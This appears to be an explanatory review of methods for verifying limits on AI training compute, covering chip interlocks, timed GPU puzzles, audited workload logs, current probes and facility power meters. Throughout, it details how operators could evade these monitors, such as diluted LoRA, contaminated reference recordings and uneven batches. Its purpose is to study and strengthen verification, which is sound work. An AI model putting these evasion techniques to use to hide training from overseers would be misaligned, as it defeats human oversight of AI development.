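The guarantee processor still needs reliable information about the main chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest an interlock, a component on the only route by which data and instructions can enter the chip. The guarantee processor then monitors everything that goes in and out, so it depends much less on the main chip's reports of its own work. The interlock can also encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it, which reveals which chips are working together.

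The interlock could go in the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Operators can already swap this card for another manufacturer's, so an interlock there would be easier to add to existing machines than a new part inside the GPU. A modern card handles up to 100 gigabytes a second, whereas an H100 exchanges about 900 with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink and 3,000 with its own memory. An interlock in the network card would therefore miss most of the traffic between GPUs in the same server. One closer to the chip would monitor more traffic but would have to be far faster.

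### Counting operations across many chips

Petrie and Aarne's main example is a count of all the operations that went into a model. It addresses two ways of misreporting a training run. A company might claim that 80% of its data centre is doing inference when all of it is being used for one training run, or present the stages of one large run as unrelated runs.

Each interlock keeps a log that starts with the number of operations its own chip has performed. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches the log. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for those already there, keeps the higher number. Adding up the entries gives the total number of operations that could have contributed to the result.

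Logging each chip's operations in a separate entry prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed along only a running total, chip A would add its own 2,000 to the 3,000 it received and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to 3,000, the correct total. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange during training.

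An operator could try to reset the count by disguising the results of an earlier run as ordinary training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could check where incoming data came from. Or the system could accept only data whose digital fingerprint an auditor had seen some months earlier. If the limit were 10^26 operations and the delay three months, an operator trying to reach 10^27 in stages would need ten runs and more than two years of waiting.

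One gap in the scheme is that it assumes each interlock can measure how many operations its chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest using performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power draw, but each of these raises the original problem of whether the data can be trusted. The guarantee processor could recalculate a random sample of the chip's results, but it would need considerable computing power of its own. Checking the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell GPU would take about 1/192 of that GPU's computing power.

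Second, the log may miss work whose results never leave a chip. Petrie and Aarne give the example of failed attempts to generate a chain of reasoning, which could amount to a lot of missed work in reinforcement learning.

FlexHEG is also still a proposal. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that chips with the system built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding it to existing servers would be quicker. In mid-2026, Rahman and Tajdari still considered it an open question whether anyone could build suitable hardware.

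Petrie and Aarne believe governments can probably break into the best existing secure enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips, so even an imperfect enclosure could be useful if opening each one were slow and left marks an inspector could find.

### Timed puzzles for untrusted chips

Monfared and colleagues consider the case in which the operator controls both the host computer and the GPU, including its firmware. Their verifier sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and measures how long it took to arrive. It does not use the counters. If other work is occupying the GPU, the answer should come late. They tested four kinds of puzzle.

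The parallel puzzle resembles Bitcoin mining. The GPU tries one input after another until a function produces a number below a target. There is no known shortcut, so a steady supply of correct answers shows that some machine is making guesses at roughly the expected rate. If a GPU makes R guesses a second and each has a probability p of success, it finds an answer every 1/(Rp) seconds on average.

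On an NVIDIA T4, an older data-centre GPU, the times for 1,000 answers followed the expected pattern. Running a small language model on the same GPU slowed the answers moderately, and a larger model slowed them more. However, individual times vary so much that the verifier has to average many of them. The uncertainty in the average time for n answers is about 1/√n, or 22% for the 20 answers that Monfared and colleagues recommend as a minimum. Reliably detecting a 5% slowdown would take about 1,600 answers.

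An operator could also defeat this puzzle by secretly using a faster GPU, answering on time with part of its capacity and training with the rest. The puzzle needs a lot of fast memory, so an ordinary processor would be a poor substitute, but a spare GPU would work well.

The sequential puzzle makes extra chips less useful. The GPU squares a number, divides the result by a large fixed number, keeps the remainder, and repeats this many times. Each step requires the previous result, so two chips can't finish a chain faster than one. A correct answer shows that some machine carried out the whole chain in order, and a short proof lets the verifier check the answer without repeating the chain.

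With 256 chains running side by side on the T4, the times varied much less than for the parallel puzzle and grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. The verifier would therefore need fewer samples. An operator could still divide the chains among several chips, or use a processor that completes each step faster. The puzzle also runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, while AI models rely mostly on tensor cores, which specialise in multiplying matrices (grids of numbers). Training that leaves the general-purpose cores fairly free might not delay the answer much.

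Monfared and colleagues designed the matrix puzzle to occupy the tensor cores. On an H100, they used matrices with 32,768 rows and columns. Multiplying two of these takes about 70 trillion operations, but the verifier can check the answer with roughly 30 billion by testing it against five random lists of numbers. In exact arithmetic, a wrong answer would pass all five checks at most 3% of the time. (GPUs round their results, so a real system would have to allow for small differences.)

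Larger language models running on the same H100 delayed the answers more. A timely answer therefore shows that some machine had enough tensor-core capacity available, which is closer to what a verifier of AI training wants to know. But that machine could be a spare GPU, or a newer one that does the multiplication quickly enough to leave time for other work.

The memory test checks whether a large block of data is still in the GPU's own memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that requires this data. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer's memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over the slower PCIe connection.

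In 550 measurements, the two cases differed by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect. When Monfared and colleagues ran a language model with 72 billion weights, some of the test data no longer fitted on the GPU and the answers were visibly slower. A timely answer is good evidence that the data was in fast GPU memory, but the operator could keep a copy on a spare GPU and use that GPU to answer.

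Monfared and colleagues also propose using tiny differences in how GPUs round numbers to identify the model of GPU that answered. This could reveal that the operator had used a different model, but two GPUs of the same model would look identical. They accept this limitation, but it is serious for a verifier looking for covert training, because large data centres have thousands of identical GPUs. The verifier could challenge every registered GPU at once, so that none was free to answer for another, but an operator with unregistered chips could still cheat.

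All four tests detect whether a GPU has spare capacity, but they don't show what else it is doing. In the experiments, the competing workloads were language models running inference, which slowed the GPU's answers to the tests as training presumably would. The tests would therefore be most useful for checking chips that an operator declares to be idle.

These tests would be less practical on busy chips. The first three use extra power and slow down permitted work if they run continuously. The memory test uses little power but needs much of the GPU's memory, leaving only 20 gigabytes free on an 80-gigabyte H100. Monfared and colleagues did not set alarm thresholds or measure detection and false-alarm rates, so their results can't yet be compared with those for the counters.

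### Auditing a company's own workload logs

A company's records can cover things that no sensor measures, including whether text produced by inference later becomes training data. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log every job on their chips and publish a summary every two weeks, which an outside auditor would verify. They want to limit the share of compute that companies use to make AI more capable.

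Each log entry would record the type of GPU, the time and the number of GPU-hours. Entries for research jobs would also link to the code and data, and entries for inference jobs would show which model ran and whether its output was later used in training. The company would then use AI and human reviewers to classify the work as capabilities research or something else. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research, 19% goes to serving customers, 7% is idle, and the rest is divided among smaller categories.

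A log can be false, just as a counter reading can. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies could evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. If the auditor knows how many chips a company has, leaving a job out of the log is difficult because the log must account for every GPU-hour, and ten thousand chips provide 3.36 million of them in two weeks. To hide the job, the company would have to record it as something else, claim that the chips were idle, or use chips unknown to the auditor. The memory test from Monfared and colleagues could help check claims that chips were idle.

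Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat the basic system and are most worried about two: using outside compute and misclassifying capabilities research. Both can happen without an outright lie. For example, managers under pressure to meet a target might gradually stretch the definition of safety research. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies explicitly state that they are doing neither, in a document that carries legal penalties for false statements. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or employees might hide work from them.

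They also suggest that each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If 10% of the compute in this category were mislabelled, a sample of 30 would miss it about 4% of the time. If 1% were mislabelled, the sample would miss it 74% of the time, although 26 reports over a year would almost certainly include at least one such project. The auditor would still have to recognise the problem from the company's description, and the sample can't reveal work that was never logged.

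Hardware could make training records harder to falsify. Petrie and Aarne describe efforts by the companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security to create a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's system, the processors use internal keys to sign a record of the software and data used. The signatures help confirm the record's contents, but the operator can still train elsewhere without creating a record.

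Dean and Larsen conclude that the basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that with stronger auditing, their proposed system could keep the error to about 6% even under this pressure. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

An error of 6% could matter a lot. The blog version considers capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. If the error is 6% of total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. For a company with a million chips as fast as the A100, 6% would be 60,000 chips, which could perform 10^26 operations in about two months at peak speed.

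## Changing the pattern of current a chip draws

A verifier can get around forged counters and logs by putting its own current probe on a chip's supply cable. Kimpson and colleagues point out that such sensors could be added to existing data centres. But the operator can still rearrange training so that the chip draws current in a pattern that resembles inference.

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested this on a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp published a detector that looks for signs of training. In November, Kimpson published one that checks whether the chip is doing the work its operator declared.

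### A coil around the supply cable

Both studies used a Rogowski coil, a long, thin spiral of wire that wraps around a cable. When the current changes, the magnetic field around the cable changes too and induces a small voltage in the coil. Electronics add up these voltages over time to recover the current. The coil doesn't touch the cable's metal, so it doesn't disturb the chip.

Gargiulo and Kulp's probe picks up variations in current that repeat between 34 and 30 million times a second, but it misses a steady current and so can't show how much power the chip uses overall. Their detector relies instead on the shape of the signal, so an operator gains nothing by scaling the whole signal up or down. Of the detector's 30 features, 22 describe how the variation divides between low and high frequencies, and 8 describe timing, such as how regularly the pattern repeats and how long the quiet spells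 last.

They took about 10 million readings a second, far more than the detector needed, because almost all the variation during AI work is slower than 20,000 cycles a second. Accuracy was 96.6% at that rate and 94.6% at 38,000 readings a second. At two bytes a reading, the lower rate reduces the data from about 1.7 terabytes per chip per day to less than 7 gigabytes.

The equipment is fairly cheap. Manifund's *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal to fund a follow-up to Rahman and Tajdari's counter study, budgets $150 for a Rogowski coil and $200 for a device that digitises several sensors at once. The project will also try magnetic, thermal and sound sensors on a machine with six GPUs.

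### The dip during the optimizer update

*FORGE* (Kukreja, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) gives figures showing how far memory speed limits the optimizer update, the most recognisable part of training. In a common setup, the chip reads and writes four numbers for every weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. Each number takes two bytes, so reading and writing all four moves 16 bytes per weight, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights. The H200's memory moved at most about 4,250 gigabytes a second in the paper's tests, so the update takes at least 30 milliseconds. A widely used version of the software reached 61% of that speed, which would make the update take about 50 milliseconds.

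The arithmetic is trivial by comparison. Each weight needs about a dozen operations, or roughly 100 billion for the whole model. At the average rate the chip achieved over a full training step, this would take about half a millisecond. (The update can't use the chip's fastest arithmetic units, so the true figure is higher, but most of the 30 milliseconds still goes on moving data.)

Arithmetic units draw less current while they wait for data. In a recording, the current stays fairly level during the forward and backward passes, drops during the update, and rises again when the next step begins. The current still varies during the update, but more slowly than in the other phases.

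Power also dips when a chip has nothing to do and, as *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) recorded, when it pauses to save a copy of the model. A detector therefore needs to examine the signal during a dip as well as the dip's depth. An idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise, so idling is fairly easy to distinguish from an update.

### Four disguises on one chip

Gargiulo and Kulp first recorded 17 language models, with 4 billion to 21 billion weights, each doing ordinary inference and three kinds of ordinary training: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and a method that processes several batches before each update. They also recorded 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting and multiplying matrices. They recorded each workload ten times, for five seconds each time, which produced 930 recordings.

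Their detector uses two random forests, similar to the pair that Rahman and Tajdari propose for the counters. It correctly classified 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, even though its training data included none of the language models used in each test. Labelling every recording as training would have been correct 55% of the time.

The test was fairly strict because each model used the same batch size for inference and training, so only the task differed. However, the inference included only prompt processing, not token generation, which takes up much of a serving chip's time. That may not matter much, because Kimpson later rebuilt the detectors and found that they never mistook token generation for training.

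Gargiulo and Kulp then acted as the operator and made 680 recordings of training they had disguised. They tried throttling, dilution with inference, diluted LoRA, and splitting the optimizer update into small pieces with inference in between, so that the update didn't cause a single long dip in current.

The table shows how much each disguise slowed training compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, for the four models with listed results. The detection rates are for detectors trained on examples of disguised training. For splitting, throttling and dilution, those examples did not include the disguise being tested.

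| Disguise | Loss of training speed | Length of a 100-day run | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the update | 28–56% | 139–226 days | At least 99% |
| Throttling | 39–42% | 164–172 days | At least 99% |
| Dilution | 48–56% | 193–228 days | At least 99% |
| Diluted LoRA | 34–69% | 151–326 days | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |

Splitting, throttling or diluting full training would add at least five weeks to a 100-day run, and the detector would still flag almost every recording. The current probe did better than Rahman and Tajdari's counters, which caught 98% of throttled training and 87% of diluted training when those disguises were held out, although the two studies didn't implement the disguises identically.

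The slowdown also depends heavily on the model. Diluted LoRA reduced the smallest model's speed by 69% and the largest's by only 34%. A verifier shouldn't assume that a disguise slows every model equally, especially as all of these models are far smaller than frontier models.

The forests calculate each feature over the whole five seconds, but in diluted LoRA the update takes up only about 1% of that time, roughly 50 milliseconds, so it barely affects the result. Gargiulo and Kulp's added rule addresses this by searching the recording for its deepest brief dip in current. If the dip is deep enough and the variation within it is mostly slow, the rule changes the verdict from inference to training. The dip was easy to find in diluted LoRA recordings because the current typically dropped by about two-thirds.

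The 98% is weaker evidence than the other results in the table, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule to catch diluted LoRA. They set its threshold using only ordinary recordings, at a level that caused no extra false alarms on them. On recordings kept out of this calibration, the rule raised the false alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the detector trained only on ordinary work and by 2.5 points for the one facing an unfamiliar disguise.

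The rule also works only if the recording contains an update. Gargiulo and Kulp shortened the training cycle for three of their models so that a complete cycle would fit into a five-second recording. Some frontier runs take longer than five seconds per step. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate about 6.2 seconds for the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. About a fifth of five-second recordings from such a run would miss the update, so a verifier should record for longer.

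### Why LoRA is hard to see and what it gives up

LoRA keeps each of the model's original weight matrices, W₀, unchanged and learns a correction to it. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the new matrix is W₀ + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, meaning that B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, B and A together contain about 131,000 weights, less than 1% as many.

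With LoRA, the chip doesn't need to calculate gradients for the frozen weights, and the optimizer update moves far less data, so training is much faster than full fine-tuning. An operator can use the saved time to run decoy inference, which makes the updates rarer and harder to spot. This slows the training less than the same amount of inference would slow full fine-tuning.

One drawback for the operator is that this limits what the model can learn. A rank of 16 means that the correction to each matrix can combine only 16 independent patterns of change. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) describes tests on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning, both at learning to follow instructions and at continued pretraining, in which a model keeps learning from large amounts of text. A rank of 256 closed the gap for instructions but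 not for continued pretraining. In the same tests, accounting for 90% of the variation in the changes made by full fine-tuning took 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA.

The restriction may help a model retain what it learned earlier, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026). *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) cites experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab suggesting that LoRA can match full fine-tuning, though generally only if developers apply it to several kinds of layer.

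How much a verifier should worry about diluted LoRA therefore depends on the rule it is enforcing. LoRA modifies an existing model, so it is a poor way to build a new frontier model, and a verifier looking for very large training runs could tolerate missing some of it. Missing it matters much more under a rule against modifying dangerous models. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could use fine-tuning to remove a model's safeguards, and a small correction like LoRA's may be enough for that.

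### Checking a chip against its declared work

Scher and Thiergart doubt that a detector built in one country would work reliably in another. The other country may use different models, software or even chips, and its programmers may be able to make training look like inference with only a modest slowdown. For example, if training keeps a chip 40% busy and inference 20%, slowing training to match would only double the time it takes. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the operator's code. The inspectors would confirm that a chip was running a permitted workload, record its activity, and later check that the chip's activity stayed close to the recording.

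Kimpson tested this idea on 23.4 hours of current measurements from one H200. The declared work was idling, prompt processing and token generation by a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson also recorded training and non-AI work for the tests.

The detector is an isolation forest built only from recordings of declared work, so it needs no examples of training or of disguises. It repeatedly splits these recordings at random, for instance into those with more or less than a certain amount of slow variation. A typical recording resembles many others, so it takes many splits to separate it from the rest. An unusual one takes few splits and gets a high score. Kimpson used further recordings of declared work to set the alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of them would exceed it.

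The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including those where training was disguised by alternating it with inference, running both at once, varying the timing, padding, or limiting the chip's power. When run continuously, it caught all 188 episodes in which Kimpson hid training between periods of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. In 47 of them, an alarm was already active when the training began. Kimpson counted these as caught because the detector rarely flagged the inference between episodes.

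The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. It raised none during token generation, but the test included only about half an hour of that, too little to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour. The test included no prompt processing.

The scores for declared and undeclared work were also close. Declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The ranges overlapped only at the start of each token-generation run, but ordinary variation between chips or software versions could widen the overlap. Training run alongside inference came closest to passing as declared work.

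Kimpson did not test diluted LoRA, the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble, so the 99.9% can't be compared directly with their 48–88%.

### When training gets into the reference recording

This method depends on the reference, the recordings of declared work that the verifier uses to build the detector and set its threshold. An incomplete reference is usually obvious. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

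If the operator secretly trains while the verifier records the reference, the monitor may fail without any sign of trouble. The threshold allows 5% of the reference windows to score above it. Windows that contain training score highest, so if they make up 5% of the recordings, they account for all the windows above the threshold, which is then higher than the scores of some hidden training. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training, about a minute and a half, to 340 windows of declared work, the detection rate for one run that combined training with inference fell to zero.

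The higher threshold also reduces false alarms, so the monitor may seem to have improved. Testing it with undisguised training wouldn't expose the problem to the verifier. Kimpson's contaminated monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, because that training's scores were high enough to exceed even the raised threshold.

Training can also contaminate the examples that the forest learns from. When training made up 7% of them, the forest classified an entire run of full fine-tuning as normal, but it still detected all the LoRA fine-tuning.

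Unintentional mistakes can also make the monitor miss training. In one of Kimpson's tests, the forest learned only from token generation, but the recordings used to set the threshold also included idling. The forest scored idling as so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores of all the training that was combined with inference. In this case, a test with undisguised training would have revealed the mistake, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of that training.

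Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and make them over several days. A reference based on about four minutes of token generation from one day flagged 11% of the rest of that run and 29% of token generation on other days. The verifier should also test the finished monitor with disguised training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible.

Witnessing is hard because an inspector has to be sure that the chip is running only the declared program. Kimpson compares this to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, which is difficult because someone has to prove that the template warhead is genuine. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with this much access might have to live on site with restricted contact with their own country, so that they couldn't pass on commercial or military secrets.

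### Recognising training and recognising departures

An alarm from Gargiulo and Kulp's detector means that a chip seems to be training, while an alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip is doing something its operator didn't declare. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time that the chip ran undeclared non-AI work, while a conventional classifier on the same chip correctly raised no alarm. The monitor also flagged a training program that discarded all its updates and so never changed the model.

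Whether these count as false alarms depends on the agreement. If operators must declare all their work, an undeclared scientific simulation is itself a breach. Kimpson argues that this requirement makes detection much easier, because the verifier no longer has to anticipate everything an honest operator might do.

A facility that serves a few models could realistically declare all its workloads, though it would need new recordings whenever it introduced one with a different pattern. This would be very hard for a cloud provider with thousands of customers who start new programs every day. Kimpson didn't test how the effort of making these recordings grows as the list of declared workloads gets longer.

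The classifier's main weakness is that it may behave unpredictably on work absent from its training data. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published data. The version trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prompt processing but missed an entire run that combined training with inference. The version trained on disguises caught that run but also flagged all the prompt processing. Differences in equipment may explain some of this, since the rebuilt detector was only 91% accurate on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings.

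A classifier did much better when Kimpson trained it on recordings from the monitored chip, including examples of its declared work. It then detected all the training that ran alongside inference and nearly all the other disguised training, but only 76% of one run with varied timing. Much of the advantage of Kimpson's method may therefore come from recording the operator's own chip. A verifier with enough access to make a trustworthy reference could run both detectors, using the departure monitor to raise alarms and the classifier to decide which ones to investigate first.

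### From one chip to a data centre

Neither study tested more than one GPU. In a large run, the chips pause to exchange gradients, which could give a detector another pattern to look for or make the optimizer update harder to pick out. Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards, and even Gargiulo and Kulp's largest would fit on a single H200.

Probes also need close physical access, which Kimpson and colleagues doubt a real agreement would often grant. Even with that access, the verifier must cover every route by which current reaches the chip. Kimpson's coil was on the main supply cable, so it missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot on the circuit board.

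Operators have a legitimate reason to object to very detailed recordings of current, which might reveal more than the verifier needs to know. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which observers worked out the structure of an AI model from a GPU's magnetic emissions. Recording current at a lower rate could reduce the risk, but neither study measured how much information would remain.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using analogue sensors for a more limited purpose, to check that an operator's declared work accounts for roughly all of its chips' activity. It proposes using network taps to check whether the declarations are accurate. Kimpson's results suggest that current measurements could help with that too, but a second source of evidence would be valuable because a minute and a half of hidden training can make a monitor ineffective.

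The tests also covered few disguises, and none was adapted to the finished detectors. A treaty party would probably know the detector, as *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload* also argues. A more informative experiment would give an operator full knowledge of Kimpson's monitor and have the operator try to hide diluted LoRA on several GPUs at once.

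## Blurring the rhythm of training at a facility power meter

A verifier who can't fit a probe to every chip could put one meter on a building's electricity supply. The meter can detect the once-a-second pulse in power use from a large training run, though it can't show what any single chip is doing. To hide the training, an operator has to blur or smooth out this pulse before it reaches the meter.

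### Why a building's power rises and falls

*Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) includes power readings from a large training job at Microsoft. A GPU's power draw can fall from near its maximum to near idle while the chips exchange gradients. In an example from *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while communicating.

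The swing is this large because the chips' power draws rise and fall together. If 10,000 chips are in step, the total swing is 10,000 times one chip's. If they vary independently, most of the highs and lows cancel, and the typical variation in the total is only 100 (the square root of 10,000) times one chip's.

The power draw of chips that serve customers varies largely independently from server to server, because serving software keeps adding and removing requests, a method called continuous batching. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes GPUs shifting rapidly between prompt processing, token generation and idling as requests arrive. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) states that inference does not create electrical patterns like those of training.

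### Simulating the meter's readings

Companies rarely publish power recordings from whole facilities, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. They took their model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which used it to study effects on the grid. Each training step has a high-power phase, which takes 55% to 80% of the step, and a low-power phase, in which power falls by about 30%. Each run has its own cadence, between one and three steps every two seconds, and the length of individual steps varies randomly by about 10%.

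Kimpson and colleagues added a slower drift in the cadence, because one overheating GPU or congested network link can hold up all the other chips for seconds to hours. A detector that monitors a single frequency loses the signal when the cadence drifts.

The inference model had to be built for the study. It combines a constant load, random fluctuations over a wide range of frequencies, and short bursts for prompt processing. The fluctuations are deliberately large because the model treats the whole service as one system, although fluctuations across many independent servers would partly cancel out. This makes the detector's task harder than it might be in practice.

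The simulated building always contains some training. One main job, either training or inference, gets 90% of the peak power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The detector therefore has to recognise a dominant training run among weaker ones.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The detector starts by turning five minutes of readings into a spectrogram, a chart of how strongly the power varies at each frequency over time. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and calculates the strength of the variation in each frame at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. A training run with a steady cadence appears as a bright horizontal line, and a run with a drifting cadence appears as a wavy one.

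The software then compares each frequency with the others in the same frame:

L(k, j) = ln S(k, j) − ln M(j)

Here S(k, j) is the strength of the variation at frequency k in frame j, and M(j) is the median strength in that frame. A contrast L of 0 is typical, and an L of 1 means that the variation is about 2.7 times as strong as the median. Because L is relative to the median, a general rise in the building's power doesn't look like a rhythm.

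Next, a method called Viterbi tracking looks for the brightest continuous path across the chart. Engineers use it to follow faint tones in sonar, and astronomers use it to search for gravitational waves. Its score is:

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

N is the number of frames, and kⱼ is the frequency that the path occupies in frame j. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second adds up how far the path moves between frames. The penalty for moving to the neighbouring frequency is λ, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. The tracker picks the path with the highest total and divides that total by N.

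A path can therefore follow a drifting cadence if the line is bright enough to pay for the moves. Random noise also produces bright spots, but they are scattered, and a path that jumps between them loses most of what it gains. In one example, a recording of inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91. (There are roughly 10⁴⁹ possible paths, but the computer doesn't have to try them all. It goes through the frames in order and keeps only the best path so far to each frequency.)

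With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the tracker found every undisguised run when drift was moderate or less, and 96% at the largest drift. A simpler detector that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of the runs when there was no drift, but only 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

### How fast the meter must be

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary one-second average would erase much of the signal. If the power completes one cycle a second, every one-second average covers one full cycle of high and low power, so all the readings come out the same.

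Averaging over τ seconds multiplies the size of a power swing that repeats f times a second by |sin(πfτ)/(πfτ)|. If the swing repeats once a second, a half-second average leaves 64% of it and a one-second average leaves none. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut the detection rate to 32%, even with 20 readings a second. Taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

The minimum of two readings a second applies only to a meter that lets fast variations through. Many meters filter them out to avoid distortion, and Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

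These requirements are modest, but existing equipment may not meet them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a monitoring system that reads critical equipment at most once every three seconds. Grid companies might provide better instruments. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from the body responsible for the reliability of North America's grid, advises transmission companies to install continuous recorders at large computing sites. It also advises grid planners to ask what share of each site's work is training or inference. The advice isn't mandatory and doesn't specify a sampling rate. Still, a site's operator would find it harder to manipulate a recorder owned by the grid company than one it owned itself.

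### Eight ways to disguise the schedule

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight disguises at a total of 46 settings, with 200 recordings at each. In 43 of the settings, the tracker found at least 95% of the training. The table gives the lowest detection rate for each disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window.

| Disguise | Class | Lowest detection rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
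| Random pauses between steps | Timing | 76% | 159% more running time |
| Gradual changes of pace | Timing | 97% | 356% more running time at one of the strongest settings |
| Very uneven batches, two forms | Timing | 45% and 27% | No extra running time for the same data, but learning costs of 267% and 93% |
| Random shifts in when steps begin | Timing | 100% | Not measured |
| Moving the cadence towards the edge of the search range | Frequency | 100% | Not measured |
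| Softening the jumps between high and low power | Waveform | 100% | Not measured |
| Padding the low-power phase with useless work | Waveform | 100% | Measured only together with random pauses |
| Diluting the run with other work | Mixing | 100% | Not measured |

Random pauses slow training considerably because a pause can only lengthen a step, so the operator can't make the timing vary widely without also slowing the average step. At the setting that hid the most, a 100-day run would take 259 days, and the tracker would still flag about three-quarters of the five-minute windows. Longer pauses raised the slowdown to 375% and hid less.

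The 100% figures for padding and dilution call for some caution. Kimpson and colleagues disguised only the main run, not the small background runs. Once padding flattens the main run, the background runs' rhythms may stand out more, and the tracker could be responding to those. In the dilution test, the power taken from the main run went to other training and fine-tuning, so the test provides little evidence about dilution with inference. However, in a separate test where unrelated work took up half the load, three other detectors also flagged every run.

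They also tested each disguise by itself. An operator could combine several, for instance by making batches somewhat uneven and smoothing the power, and the detection rate for combinations is unknown.

### Why uneven batches slow the learning

Varying the batch size is the only tested method that hid a large share of the training without slowing the chips. Each chip usually processes several small groups of examples and adds up the results before the chips exchange gradients. If the number of groups varies greatly from step to step, the length of the high-power phase varies too, and the regular rhythm disappears. The chips never sit idle, but the model learns less from the same data.

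Kimpson and colleagues explain the loss with a formula that McCandlish and colleagues published in 2018. A gradient calculated from a few examples is only a rough guide to the best change in the weights. A larger batch gives a better estimate, but with diminishing returns:

h(B) = B / (B + B_noise)

Here h(B) is the progress made by one step with batch size B, as a fraction of the progress from a perfectly accurate gradient. B_noise is the batch size at which a step makes half of that progress. Suppose an operator's normal batch size is B_noise. Two normal steps then make 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit of progress. If the operator instead uses one batch of 0.2 times the normal size and one of 1.8 times, the total amount of data is the same, but the progress falls to 0.17 + 0.64 = 0.81. The operator then needs about 24% more data to make the same progress as before.

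For a schedule with many different batch sizes G and a normal size G₀, the extra data needed is:

Δ = [h(G₀)/G₀] ÷ [mean of h(G) / mean of G] − 1

Effective disguises need far more variation than in the example, so they make training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by training a small, 30-million-weight language model on 400 million tokens. One form of the disguise roughly tripled the average batch size. The disguised run ended no better than an ordinary run after about 109 million tokens, so it needed 267% more tokens to reach the same result. Another form kept the average batch size unchanged and needed 93% more tokens. It was also harder to detect, with a detection rate of 27% per window instead of 45%. When they tuned the training settings separately for the disguised and ordinary runs, the extra tokens needed fell from 93% to 81%.

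If these overheads held for a frontier model, a 100-day run would take between 193 and 367 days on the same chips. But the tested model had 30 million weights, thousands of times fewer than today's largest, and the overhead depends on how the normal batch compares with B_noise. For the form with the higher overhead, the formula predicts 184% when B_noise equals the normal batch and 53% when B_noise is 16 times as large. An operator whose normal batches are small relative to B_noise would therefore have a much lower overhead. However, the formula may underestimate the overhead, since it predicted 163% for the small model and the measured figure was 267%.

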